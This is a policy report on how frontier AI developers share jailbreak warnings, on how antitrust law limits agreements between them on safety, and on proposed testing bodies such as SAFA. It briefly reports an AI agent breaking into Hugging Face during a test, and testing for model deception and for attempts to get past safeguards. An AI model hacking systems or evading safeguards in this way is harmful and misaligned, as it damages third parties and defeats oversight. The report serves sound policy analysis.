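Sharing may not be enough to stop the copying either. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considers the industry's defences necessary but insufficient and wants the government to act. It notes that, according to Anthropic, large-scale distillation still needs a lot of computing power, so export controls on advanced chips could also limit it.

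### How aviation and cybersecurity do it

The FMF cites aviation as an industry that has solved similar problems. Since 1976, NASA has collected voluntary safety reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA can't punish anyone, and it removes names before it shares a report. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. The scheme does not protect people who commit crimes or have accidents, and airlines must still report accidents to a separate government body.

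In cybersecurity, companies in the same sector, such as banking or electricity, often belong to an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). Members report signs of attacks to the centre, which warns the others and labels each warning to show how widely they may share it. In 2015, Congress passed a law that protected companies from lawsuits over sharing information on cyber threats, but the protection expires unless Congress renews it.

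ISACs mostly serve organisations that want to defend themselves. For researchers who find a flaw in someone else's product, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to the CERT Coordination Center, which has taken reports since 1988. It contacts every affected company and gives them time to fix the flaw. It then publishes an advisory, so no single company can keep the finding secret for ever.

| | Who receives reports | What protects those who report | What the public can read |
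|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA | Removal of names; usually no penalty for accidental violations | A database of anonymised reports and a monthly bulletin |
| ISACs | The centre and its members | Confidentiality rules and some legal protection | Some alerts |
| CERT Coordination Center | The centre, then all affected companies | A neutral go-between and a route to publication | Advisories, once a fix exists |
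| FMF channel | FMF members | Confidentiality and limits on use | General summaries |

The FMF channel most resembles an ISAC, and Meserole described it to Congress as complementing the existing centres.

Copying the aviation system would be difficult. Removing names does little to hide a report's source when there are only six companies, rather than many thousands of pilots, especially if the report describes a model that only one company could have built. The aviation system also protects individuals, while the FMF agreement is between companies. No term the FMF has published gives an engineer the right to warn competitors if she thinks her employer should do so.

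The CERT Coordination Center's approach to publication is easier to copy. The FMF could wait until members had fixed a flaw and then publish a short account without the dangerous details. This would slightly embarrass members, but developers outside the FMF would learn which kinds of attack to look for.

Outside researchers have the most to gain from a neutral recipient of jailbreak reports. OpenAI and Anthropic pay them for jailbreaks related to CBRN weapons, but only if they accept strict confidentiality. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether a researcher who accepts these terms is allowed to warn a second company about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. The first company could send the warning through the FMF instead, but the researcher would not know whether it had.

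Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would grade jailbreaks, notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, and publish how long each fix took. In July 2026, researchers at MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. The tool is at an early stage and works only if the companies respond to the reports.

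### Opening the channel to others

In February 2026 the FMF said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to build further channels with governments where needed. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement to other companies and only exploring what it might share with governments, and it had not named any company, agency or date.

By December 2026 there was no public sign that anyone outside the six members had joined the agreement. A late-June copy of the FMF's page on information sharing listed nothing after the May brief. In September the FMF's publications list had no newer brief on information sharing, and press coverage that autumn did not report an extension. A confidential pilot could have started without an announcement, but the FMF had publicised the original agreement when it was signed.

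SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is an obvious candidate to join the FMF's channel, but access alone may not be enough. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A new participant would need someone to read the warnings who has the authority to act on them, so the FMF could reasonably require each one to name a contact and agree to a maximum response time before joining.

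Governments depend on what each company tells them. After the Fable 5 case, Anthropic pledged to give officials its threat reports before publication, let them test new safeguards, and take part in a government clearing house for software vulnerabilities that a presidential order of 2 June had established. Officials would still need warnings from other developers to see whether a weakness affects the whole industry.

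Two FMF members, OpenAI and Anthropic, were also negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). Neither would keep the other's data. Cross-testing could find flaws that a company misses in its own model, but each warning would reach one competitor instead of five unless the two companies also used the FMF channel.

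## What competition law lets rival companies agree

An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's models would be a deal between competitors. Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, allows many such deals but not all. The same limits apply whenever members of an industry body meet, because almost anything they decide together is an agreement between competitors.

### Why agreements between competitors are suspect

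Companies that compete have to offer lower prices or better products to win customers. If they agree not to, customers lose out and may have nowhere else to go. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on such agreements, therefore prohibits those that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can usually take the same step on its own. For example, Anthropic can delay a model for six months because it is worried about safety, but if it delays in exchange for Google's promise to do the same, both companies could face a lawsuit.

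US courts treat price-fixing as illegal in itself ("per se" illegal), and they usually treat agreements to divide up customers or cut output the same way. Companies can't defend these agreements by showing that they meant well. Executives can go to prison, and customers who sue can recover three times their losses.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can reply that it also helped competition, for example by letting them make something that none of them could make alone. The plaintiff can then argue that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. If that argument fails, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

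Public safety is hard to weigh in this process. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that engineers who competed on price would design dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was harmful. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling arguably prevents officials from offsetting lost competition with safety benefits.

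AI companies can probably still argue that safety makes a product better for its buyers. This is clearly true of a safeguard that stops an AI agent from deleting a customer's files. But a safeguard against biological weapons mostly protects people who never bought the product, so it is harder to present as a benefit to competition.

### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

No court has ruled on these agreements between AI developers, so the table gives the likely treatment under US law.

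| Agreement | Likely treatment | Riskier if | Safer if |
|---|---|---|---|
| To share a software weakness | Courts would weigh its effects and probably allow it | The warning includes prices or launch dates | It contains only technical details |
| To use the same test method | Courts would weigh its effects and usually allow it | The test favours the members' own products | The method is public and optional |
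| Not to release models below a safety standard | Courts would probably weigh its effects, with a real chance of finding it illegal | Members punish companies that ignore it | Each company decides for itself whether to adopt it |
| To slow development | Courts might find it illegal in itself | Members agree on dates, spending or limits on capability | A law requires it |

When a company tells rivals about a weakness in an AI model, the legal risk depends mostly on what else the message contains. The company can describe a jailbreak and a filter that blocks it without affecting how anyone competes. If it adds that the flaw is in a model due out in March at half the current price, competitors could use the release date and price to adjust their own plans.

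**Agreeing a test method.** If six companies agree to use the same 200 cyber tasks, buyers can compare their models, and each company still decides what to do about its score. But members of an industry body could choose a test that keeps competitors out. Makers of steel electrical conduit once packed a standards meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code, and in 1988 the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to them. An AI body could cause similar harm by adopting a test that only companies with huge computing budgets can afford to run.

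A shared standard for release restricts what members may sell, so customers could lose a model they would otherwise have had. Suppose the members agree not to release any model that completes more than 10 of 20 simulated cyberattacks with its safeguards on. They can defend this limit more easily if they have evidence for the number 10 and let each company choose how to meet it. The commentator aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set such a threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model clears it.

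The standard carries much more legal risk if members enforce it together. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out computing power. If they agreed to refuse service to any developer that failed the test, they could shut down a competitor that had never accepted the standard. A court could see that as a boycott, even if all three sincerely believed in the test.

**Agreeing to slow down.** Courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's guide *AI Pacing Agreements*. In a close European precedent, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in 2021 because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The car makers had held back a cleaner product, while AI companies would say that a slowdown makes theirs safer. But the case shows that companies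 can break competition law by limiting technical progress, even without discussing prices.

US antitrust law generally doesn't apply to joint petitions for new laws, so companies could campaign together for a legally required slowdown, though they could not safely agree to one among themselves.

### What American rules protect

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, said in a 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says the statement covers technical information such as signs of an attack and defensive measures. It therefore applies to warnings about stolen passwords or attacks on a company's servers and, by analogy, to warnings about many jailbreaks. It doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate on capabilities,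 release dates or the pace of development. The statement was still in effect in September 2026. It describes how officials intend to use their powers, so private plaintiffs can still sue, although courts may find it persuasive.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from federal antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. It doesn't permit them to fix prices, organise boycotts or exchange plans for future competition.

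The Act covers only part of frontier AI safety, because it defines threats by what they do to information systems. It probably covers a hidden instruction that makes an AI agent leak a customer's data, but probably not a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a virus, since that doesn't harm the computer system. Congress let the Act lapse at the end of September 2025 and then revived it for limited periods, so companies need to check that it is in force before they rely on it in December 2026.

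Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, courts must judge standards work by its effects on competition. If a standards organisation has notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses from it, not three times that amount. The law could cover AI safety standards, but it protects the organisation, not the companies that take part. To qualify, an organisation needs an open process, a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) would probably not qualify in its present form, because only frontier developers can join.

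The 2004 law extended the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which gives similar protection to joint research ventures. A joint project to build safety tests could use that Act. Holland & Knight think the Act only partly protects agreements on the pace of development.

From 2000, the DOJ and FTC had general guidelines on how competitors could work together, with "safety zones" for agreements they would normally not challenge. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*, the agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated methods and didn't address technologies such as AI. DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) reports that the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on 23 February 2026. The comment period closed in May,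 and by December there was no public sign of new guidelines.

Without guidelines, a company can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells it in advance whether the department intends to challenge a plan. In 2000 the department sent a favourable letter to the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted energy companies to exchange information on cyber threats. The FMF's channel is similar enough to make this a useful precedent. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department relaunched the business review programme on 8 July 2026 and four weeks later withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. A favourable letter therefore gives a company some assurance, but the department can later withdraw it.

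### What changes in the European Union

An agreement allowed in the United States can still be illegal in Europe, where all these companies sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. If an agreement has that object, regulators don't need to prove its effects, much as with agreements that are automatically illegal in the United States. The companies can still defend it if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only necessary restrictions and leaves real competition in the market.

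The European Commission's 2023 horizontal guidelines explain how it applies Article 101 to agreements between competitors. Their chapters on standards and exchanging information are relevant to AI companies, though neither deals specifically with AI safety. A standard normally raises no problem if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply and everyone can use the result on fair terms. An agreement that doesn't meet one of these conditions isn't automatically illegal, but the Commission would need to look at it more closely.

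The FMF's briefs are optional and free to read, so they meet some of these conditions. They don't meet the condition on participation, because outsiders can't vote on their recommendations. A binding agreement on releases would also fail the condition on compliance.

The guidelines also have a chapter on sustainability agreements, which can have social or environmental aims. AI companies might argue that safety counts as such an aim, but relying on that argument to justify an agreement to slow development would be risky.

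### The dispute over an exemption

The present dispute began with information sharing. In his June 2026 testimony to Congress, Meserole, the FMF's executive director, asked for clear guidance on "what types of security-related information can be shared" under existing antitrust law, but did not ask for an exemption. He also asked when the public could see sensitive information that companies had volunteered to government agencies.

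On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow development of frontier models. He also asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competing developers could coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks. He said they did not need a waiver for these discussions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

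OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less than this suggests. The talks Lehane described seem to have been about working together on safety, which existing law often allows. A joint slowdown carries far more legal risk, so a company that wanted one would have good reason to ask for protection.

Federal officials were open to issuing guidance but much less open to granting an exemption. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that the government was considering updating the 2014 statement to cover AI threats. He also offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but none had asked, according to *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a version of a Bloomberg report published by the Argentine outlet Perfil. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure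 sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This exemption went well beyond what Meserole had requested in June.

Antitrust experts mostly agreed with the officials. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published a panel's anonymous answers to its questions about coordinated slowdowns. Most panelists opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance or prompt business review letters. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

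### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a set of conditions under which a company knows it won't face enforcement. Its supporters argue that uncertainty alone can stop useful work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial. That is plausible for a cautious legal department, but the FMF's members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after the guidelines were withdrawn, so uncertainty didn't stop all such work.

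The proposals differ in what a company would have to show:

- The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, wants safe harbours for companies with a combined market share of up to 20%, or 25% for joint research.
- The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wants safe harbours specifically for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.
- Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber or biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data.

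A safe harbour based on market share would do little for the FMF, whose members together almost certainly have far more than 25% of any market for frontier models. It would help small developers more. The senators' proposal fits the FMF's channel much better because it covers most of what members already share, but it would not protect an agreement to slow down. Its supporters had put it into the annual defence bill by September, according to Bloomberg's unnamed source. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was still working on the bill in November, so companies could not yet rely on the proposal.

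Exempting an agreed slowdown would be a much larger concession. If officials could not see what the companies had agreed, they could not tell whether a delay was for safety tests or for profit. A law that set the pace directly would avoid this problem, because Congress would decide how much caution to require instead of leaving companies to negotiate it privately.

### Whether the companies have formed a cartel

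On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of using fear to get competition rules relaxed. He made the accusation in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, where he also called them "a cartel by any other name". He accepts that AI needs safeguards, but objects to a few companies writing the rules.

Gomez gives two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognised three credit-rating agencies but published no criteria for others to qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. The agencies, which were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, gave top ratings to bonds backed by risky mortgages before the financial crisis of 2008. In 1985 European car makers won a broad exemption from competition rules after arguing that safety required them to control who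 sold and serviced their vehicles.

In both cases, a government gave a few companies special status, which is a good argument against a broad exemption and a warning for the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Neither case is evidence that AI companies have already formed a cartel, which would require competitors to agree to limit competition between them, for example on price or output.

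There is no public evidence of such an agreement in the FMF's work. Its briefs are optional, and its information-sharing agreement lets recipients use what they receive only for purposes connected with safety and security. This evidence is incomplete because outsiders can't read the private exchanges.

The public calls for a slowdown are closer to Gomez's description. On 18 September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, hoping to represent subscribers nationwide. They claim the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when leading figures at OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the agreement will make their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company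 slowing down on its own.

The complainants will need to show that the companies agreed to something. Public support for the same idea is weaker evidence of that than a private promise about training or release dates. The complaint also cites the July statement by AI company employees, but that statement asked governments to act, and the law usually protects such petitions.

Competition between the companies also makes a lasting cartel difficult. According to Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants no part in one. If the others slowed down, Meta could take their customers. But some of the companies own stakes in rivals, which gives them a reason to compete less fiercely. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic.

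The companies reply that they are cooperating on safety, as other industries do, and Lehane gave aviation as an example. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry wanted to coordinate and "make sure we have enough time to do this safely", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Aviation is a good precedent for sharing accident reports but a poor one for agreeing to take more time, which is what worries antitrust lawyers.

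Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has an interest in the outcome, as they do. On the public evidence, it is wrong to call the FMF's published work and information sharing a "cartel". The term would fit a private agreement to hold back models, whatever the reason, but nobody has yet shown that one exists.

### Safeguards a body can adopt

Each project should have a written scope that names the risk, the information members may exchange and the decisions they may make. It should be specific enough for an engineer to know what to leave out, such as "Develop a test for whether a model can find flaws in hospital software" rather than "Improve AI safety".

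An antitrust lawyer can approve a meeting's agenda, attend the discussion and stop it if necessary. For example, an engineer might explain that the hospital test takes six weeks, which is useful to everyone. If she adds that her company will therefore postpone its spring model, the lawyer should interrupt before anyone from another company answers. Lawyers are expensive for a small body, and they accounted for about a fifth of the Frontier Model Forum's spending in its first year.

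Members can send sensitive results to the industry body's own staff, who remove launch dates, costs and model names before passing on the rest. This won't always hide which company sent the results, but it keeps out details that nobody needs for safety. Staff can also combine results, for example by reporting that four of six models failed a test.

Members can agree on how to measure a danger and leave each company to decide whether to release its model. They should also remain free to be more careful than the standard requires, a freedom that BMW, Volkswagen and Daimler had agreed to give up. This protects competition, but it also means an industry body can't stop a member from taking a risk the others consider unacceptable. Members who want a limit that binds everyone need a government to set it.

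An industry body should let smaller developers, customers and independent researchers comment on a draft standard, vote on the final version and appeal if a test excludes them unfairly. It should publish the standard and the reasons for it, and charge little or nothing for its use. Information about jailbreaks still has to be shared privately, so the body should run its standards work separately from that exchange, with different rules on who can take part.

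Before starting a project that might limit model releases, an industry body can ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter. The body would have to describe its plan in detail, and the department could refuse to approve it. The Frontier Model Forum could start with its information-sharing agreement, which members have already written down and lawyers have reviewed.

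## Moving from advice to testing and audit

Competition law lets members of an industry body agree on how to measure a danger, provided that each decides for itself whether to release its model. This arrangement gives the body no way to fail a member. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) recommends outside checks "where appropriate", but a company that never finds them appropriate can stay a member and keep selling. In 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both asked for a stronger organisation that tests models and can act on a bad result.

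### What a body needs before it can test

Suppose a new body wants to find out whether AI models can break into hospitals' computer systems. It builds 100 simulated hospital networks and decides that developers should not sell a model that breaks into more than 10 of them.

An industry body that tests models needs a rule on which ones to test. The rule could cover every model trained with more than a set amount of computation, which is easy to check but misses a small model that is very good at hacking. It could instead use benchmark scores, which measure ability more directly, but somebody has to run the benchmarks first, and a developer might keep a model's score just below the threshold. The rule should also settle whether an updated model needs a new test and whether the body covers models that a company uses only internally.

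The test protocol can determine whether a model passes. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into any given network on each attempt. If the body allows one attempt per network, the model should break into about five of 100 networks and pass. If it allows ten independent attempts per network, the model should break into about 40 (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40) and fail badly. The protocol must also specify which tools the model may use and whether its safeguards are on.

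AI agents are even harder to test, because they can reach the right result in a dangerous way. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, gives the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a huge mistake on the way. Testers who checked only the booking would miss the mistake. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

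Testers need access to the model the company will sell and enough time to study it. They often need a second version without safeguards, since an attacker may find a way around them. They also need to understand both hospital networks and AI models, and they shouldn't depend on the developer for their next contract. Few groups meet all these conditions, as the AI Safety Fund found when it learned that two of its grantees also worked for developers.

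A failed test needs a consequence, such as a published result, a delayed release or a fine, and the developer needs someone to appeal to. If its model breaks into 12 of the 100 networks, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 20%, so the developer can fairly argue that the model might be under the limit of 10%. Someone other than the original testers should decide whether to run the test again. The decision should be quick, because an appeal that took a year would end after the model had been replaced. David Robinson, who helped to lead OpenAI's safety team until he resigned, says in the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) that developers now bring out new generations of models within weeks of each other.

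### How FINRA does it

The plans for an AI standards body mostly copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA writes and enforces rules, monitors the markets for manipulation, licenses brokers and settles disputes.

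FINRA's power comes mainly from federal securities law, which requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it. In the mid-2020s it covered about 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 individual brokers. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public, so firms can't realistically resign in protest.

FINRA's members have limited control over its rules. FINRA has to file each proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and can reject it. People from outside the industry also outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board.

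FINRA's examiners inspect every firm at least once every four years, and the riskier ones more often. They can demand records and question staff, and FINRA can bar a broker who refuses to answer. In the early 2020s it imposed roughly $50 million to $100 million in fines each year and typically barred around 200 people from the industry. Its largest penalty in that period was against the trading app Robinhood, which in 2021 had to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in compensation to customers.

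A firm or broker can appeal to a committee inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court thought that a private organisation probably can't make the final decision on who may stay in business. A private AI body with the power to keep a model off the market would face the same objection.

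| What a testing body needs | FINRA | A voluntary body of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Almost all brokers, by law | Companies that choose to join |
| Protocol | Rules that the SEC has reviewed | Methods that members accept |
| Access | A duty to hand over records and answer questions | Whatever each company agrees to give |
| Testers | Its own examiners | Its own staff, contractors or members' employees |
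| Consequences | Fines, suspensions and bars | Bad publicity or loss of membership |
| Appeal | An internal committee, the SEC and the courts | Whatever the body sets up |

A voluntary body can write a good protocol, hire testers and appoint an appeal panel without anyone's permission, but a company can resign when it doesn't like the result. Members could reduce this problem by signing a legally enforceable contract that commits them for several years and lets the body fine them. However, the contract would bind only the companies that signed it, and those companies probably need it least.

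FINRA can also expel one small broker out of 3,200 with little effect on its fee income. Even with a law behind it, an AI body with only a few members, such as the FMF, would lose a noticeable part of its income by expelling any of them, and its staff would know that.

FINRA's daily work also differs quite a bit from testing AI models. It checks how firms and brokers behave, mostly after they have acted, and seldom decides whether a new product is safe to sell. A body that tested each model before release would work more like a drug regulator. Even FINRA's powers don't guarantee results. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member for years, and FINRA's examiners did not uncover his fraud before it collapsed in 2008.

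### The Hassabis proposal

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, published the best-known proposal for an AI version of FINRA on 14 July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called on the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI, either as a partnership between government and industry or as a self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August but remains DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

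The body would work roughly as follows:

1. It chooses a set of benchmarks and a score on each. A model that reaches the scores counts as "Frontier-class", wherever it comes from and whether or not its weights are public. Other models, for example from start-ups or universities, are exempt.
2. The developer voluntarily hands over the model for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test the model for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas. It also looks for deception and for attempts to get past safeguards.
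4. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weakness.
5. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a pass becomes compulsory for sale in the US market.

Hassabis expects the body to update its tests perhaps every quarter at first. It would initially write them with the developers, and later write its own in secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them. He also wants the body to encourage a market of outside auditors and, if the danger became serious enough, to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

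Most of the money would come from the industry. He gives no budget, but says funding would have to be "substantial" to pay for first-rate experts and large amounts of computing power. The FMF's $3 million a year would cover only a small part of this.

In his text, Hassabis wrote only that the board should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a board with an independent majority, which might include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He wanted the body to be running before the end of the year.

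The proposal drew support from companies that seldom agree. According to TechCentral, the chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed it within a day or so, and Elon Musk of xAI called it "a thoughtful framework overall". This support is encouraging but untested, since nobody had yet asked the companies to hold back a product.

Starting with a voluntary stage is sensible because nobody knows how to write a reliable pass mark for a frontier model, and a flawed compulsory test could block safe models and let dangerous ones through. But Hassabis does not say what evidence would show that the tests are ready, or when they should be, so companies could remain in the voluntary stage for years. In TechCentral, the former communications regulator Tom Wheeler calls a voluntary standard "only a suggestion" and points out that international standards on banking and money laundering worked because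 countries faced real consequences for ignoring them.

The period of "up to 30 days" is also short for some of the most useful tests. A body could run thousands of automated questions in that time, but it would struggle to finish a laboratory study with novices. It could start sooner by testing an earlier version of the model, though the developer might then change the model before release.

A more serious gap is that the review happens just before release, but a model can do harm earlier. In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's own tests, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. A review of only finished products would have come too late to prevent this. Hassabis encourages developers to adopt strong internal security, but his plan doesn't require anyone to inspect that security.

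Enforcement against Chinese developers is the other obvious gap. Hassabis wants the rules to cover every frontier model regardless of origin. The US government could keep a model that failed the test off the American market, but it could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing the model's weights for anyone to download.

The proposed body might not have prevented the Fable 5 shutdown in June, when the government's export controls led Anthropic to take two models offline, because the government would have kept the same legal powers and could still have used them. But the body would have given officials a published test and a routine way to deal with the flaw that Amazon found. Companies like the proposal partly because it offers them a more predictable process.

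### From a public-private plan to SAFA

On 15 September OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of the Hassabis proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight, which had been part of the plan. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

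OpenAI has confirmed the joint work. Most other details, including the name, timetable, functions and candidates for senior jobs, come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Stan, reporting for the technology site The Next Web, noted that the site had not independently verified the story.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, is the fullest account of the government's part outside The Information, whose story it summarises. It reports that the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, which stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new controls. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved.

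This changes more than the timetable. In the Hassabis version, a voluntary test would become compulsory through federal oversight. SAFA would start without that oversight and with no stated enforcement powers. It could still help make testing compulsory, since Congress would find it easier to require a test that already worked.

#### What it would do

According to 李, a working group had planned four functions for SAFA.

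SAFA would help third parties test models before release. For example, it might write a standard access contract so that each testing group would not have to negotiate with each company over how many days of access it gets and whether it may publish its results.

The industry body would set rules on how developers report safety and security incidents. The FMF is not involved in mandatory reporting, so this would be new work for an industry body. The rules would need to define what counts as an incident, including whether near misses count.

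SAFA would spell out how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made. For example, a promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release could become a requirement to run certain tests a set number of days ahead and publish the scores. The FMF's mandate has never included setting requirements like these.

**Accrediting auditors.** It would decide which organisations and people are qualified to audit a frontier developer. This is needed soon because six companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They may well choose their auditors before anyone has agreed what an auditor should know. In October the United Nations envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, also called for certified independent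 auditors and for minimum testing standards like those in accounting, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must*.

Accreditation might become SAFA's strongest power. If investors, insurers or governments required a SAFA-approved audit, developers outside SAFA would have a practical reason to buy one. But the companies being audited would then control the body that decides who may audit them. American accounting had a similar arrangement until 2002, when Congress responded to the Enron scandal by creating a separate board to inspect auditors.

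#### Who might run it

The working group discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. Its list of possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised Donald Trump's White House on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Joe Biden. It also included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. The companies had not formally contacted others on the list.

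Krishnan would be an interesting choice for a testing body because, while at the White House, he told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves drugs.

Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the US government's testing centre. Both have the right expertise, but Christiano's board seat would be a clear conflict of interest if SAFA judged an OpenAI model. It is hard to find people who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies that build them, so SAFA would need a rule on when an adviser must step aside.

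#### What was still undecided

SAFA's coverage was unclear. The body would write the benchmarks used to decide which models need an assessment, but the working group had not settled who could join. The group did not expect the first round to cover Meta or many open-source developers, though their models might come under the standards later if they became capable enough. Meta would probably resist, since Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products.

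Leaving these developers out at first makes SAFA easier to start, but it gives SAFA the same problem as the FMF, with competitors who don't follow its standards. When the standard does reach open-source developers, three of their competitors will already have written it. Some people in the industry told The Information that they feared this.

The working group also had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted it to supplement the tests that the government already runs through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, because they doubted that the centre had enough money and staff to test increasingly complex models. They had not settled how to divide the work.

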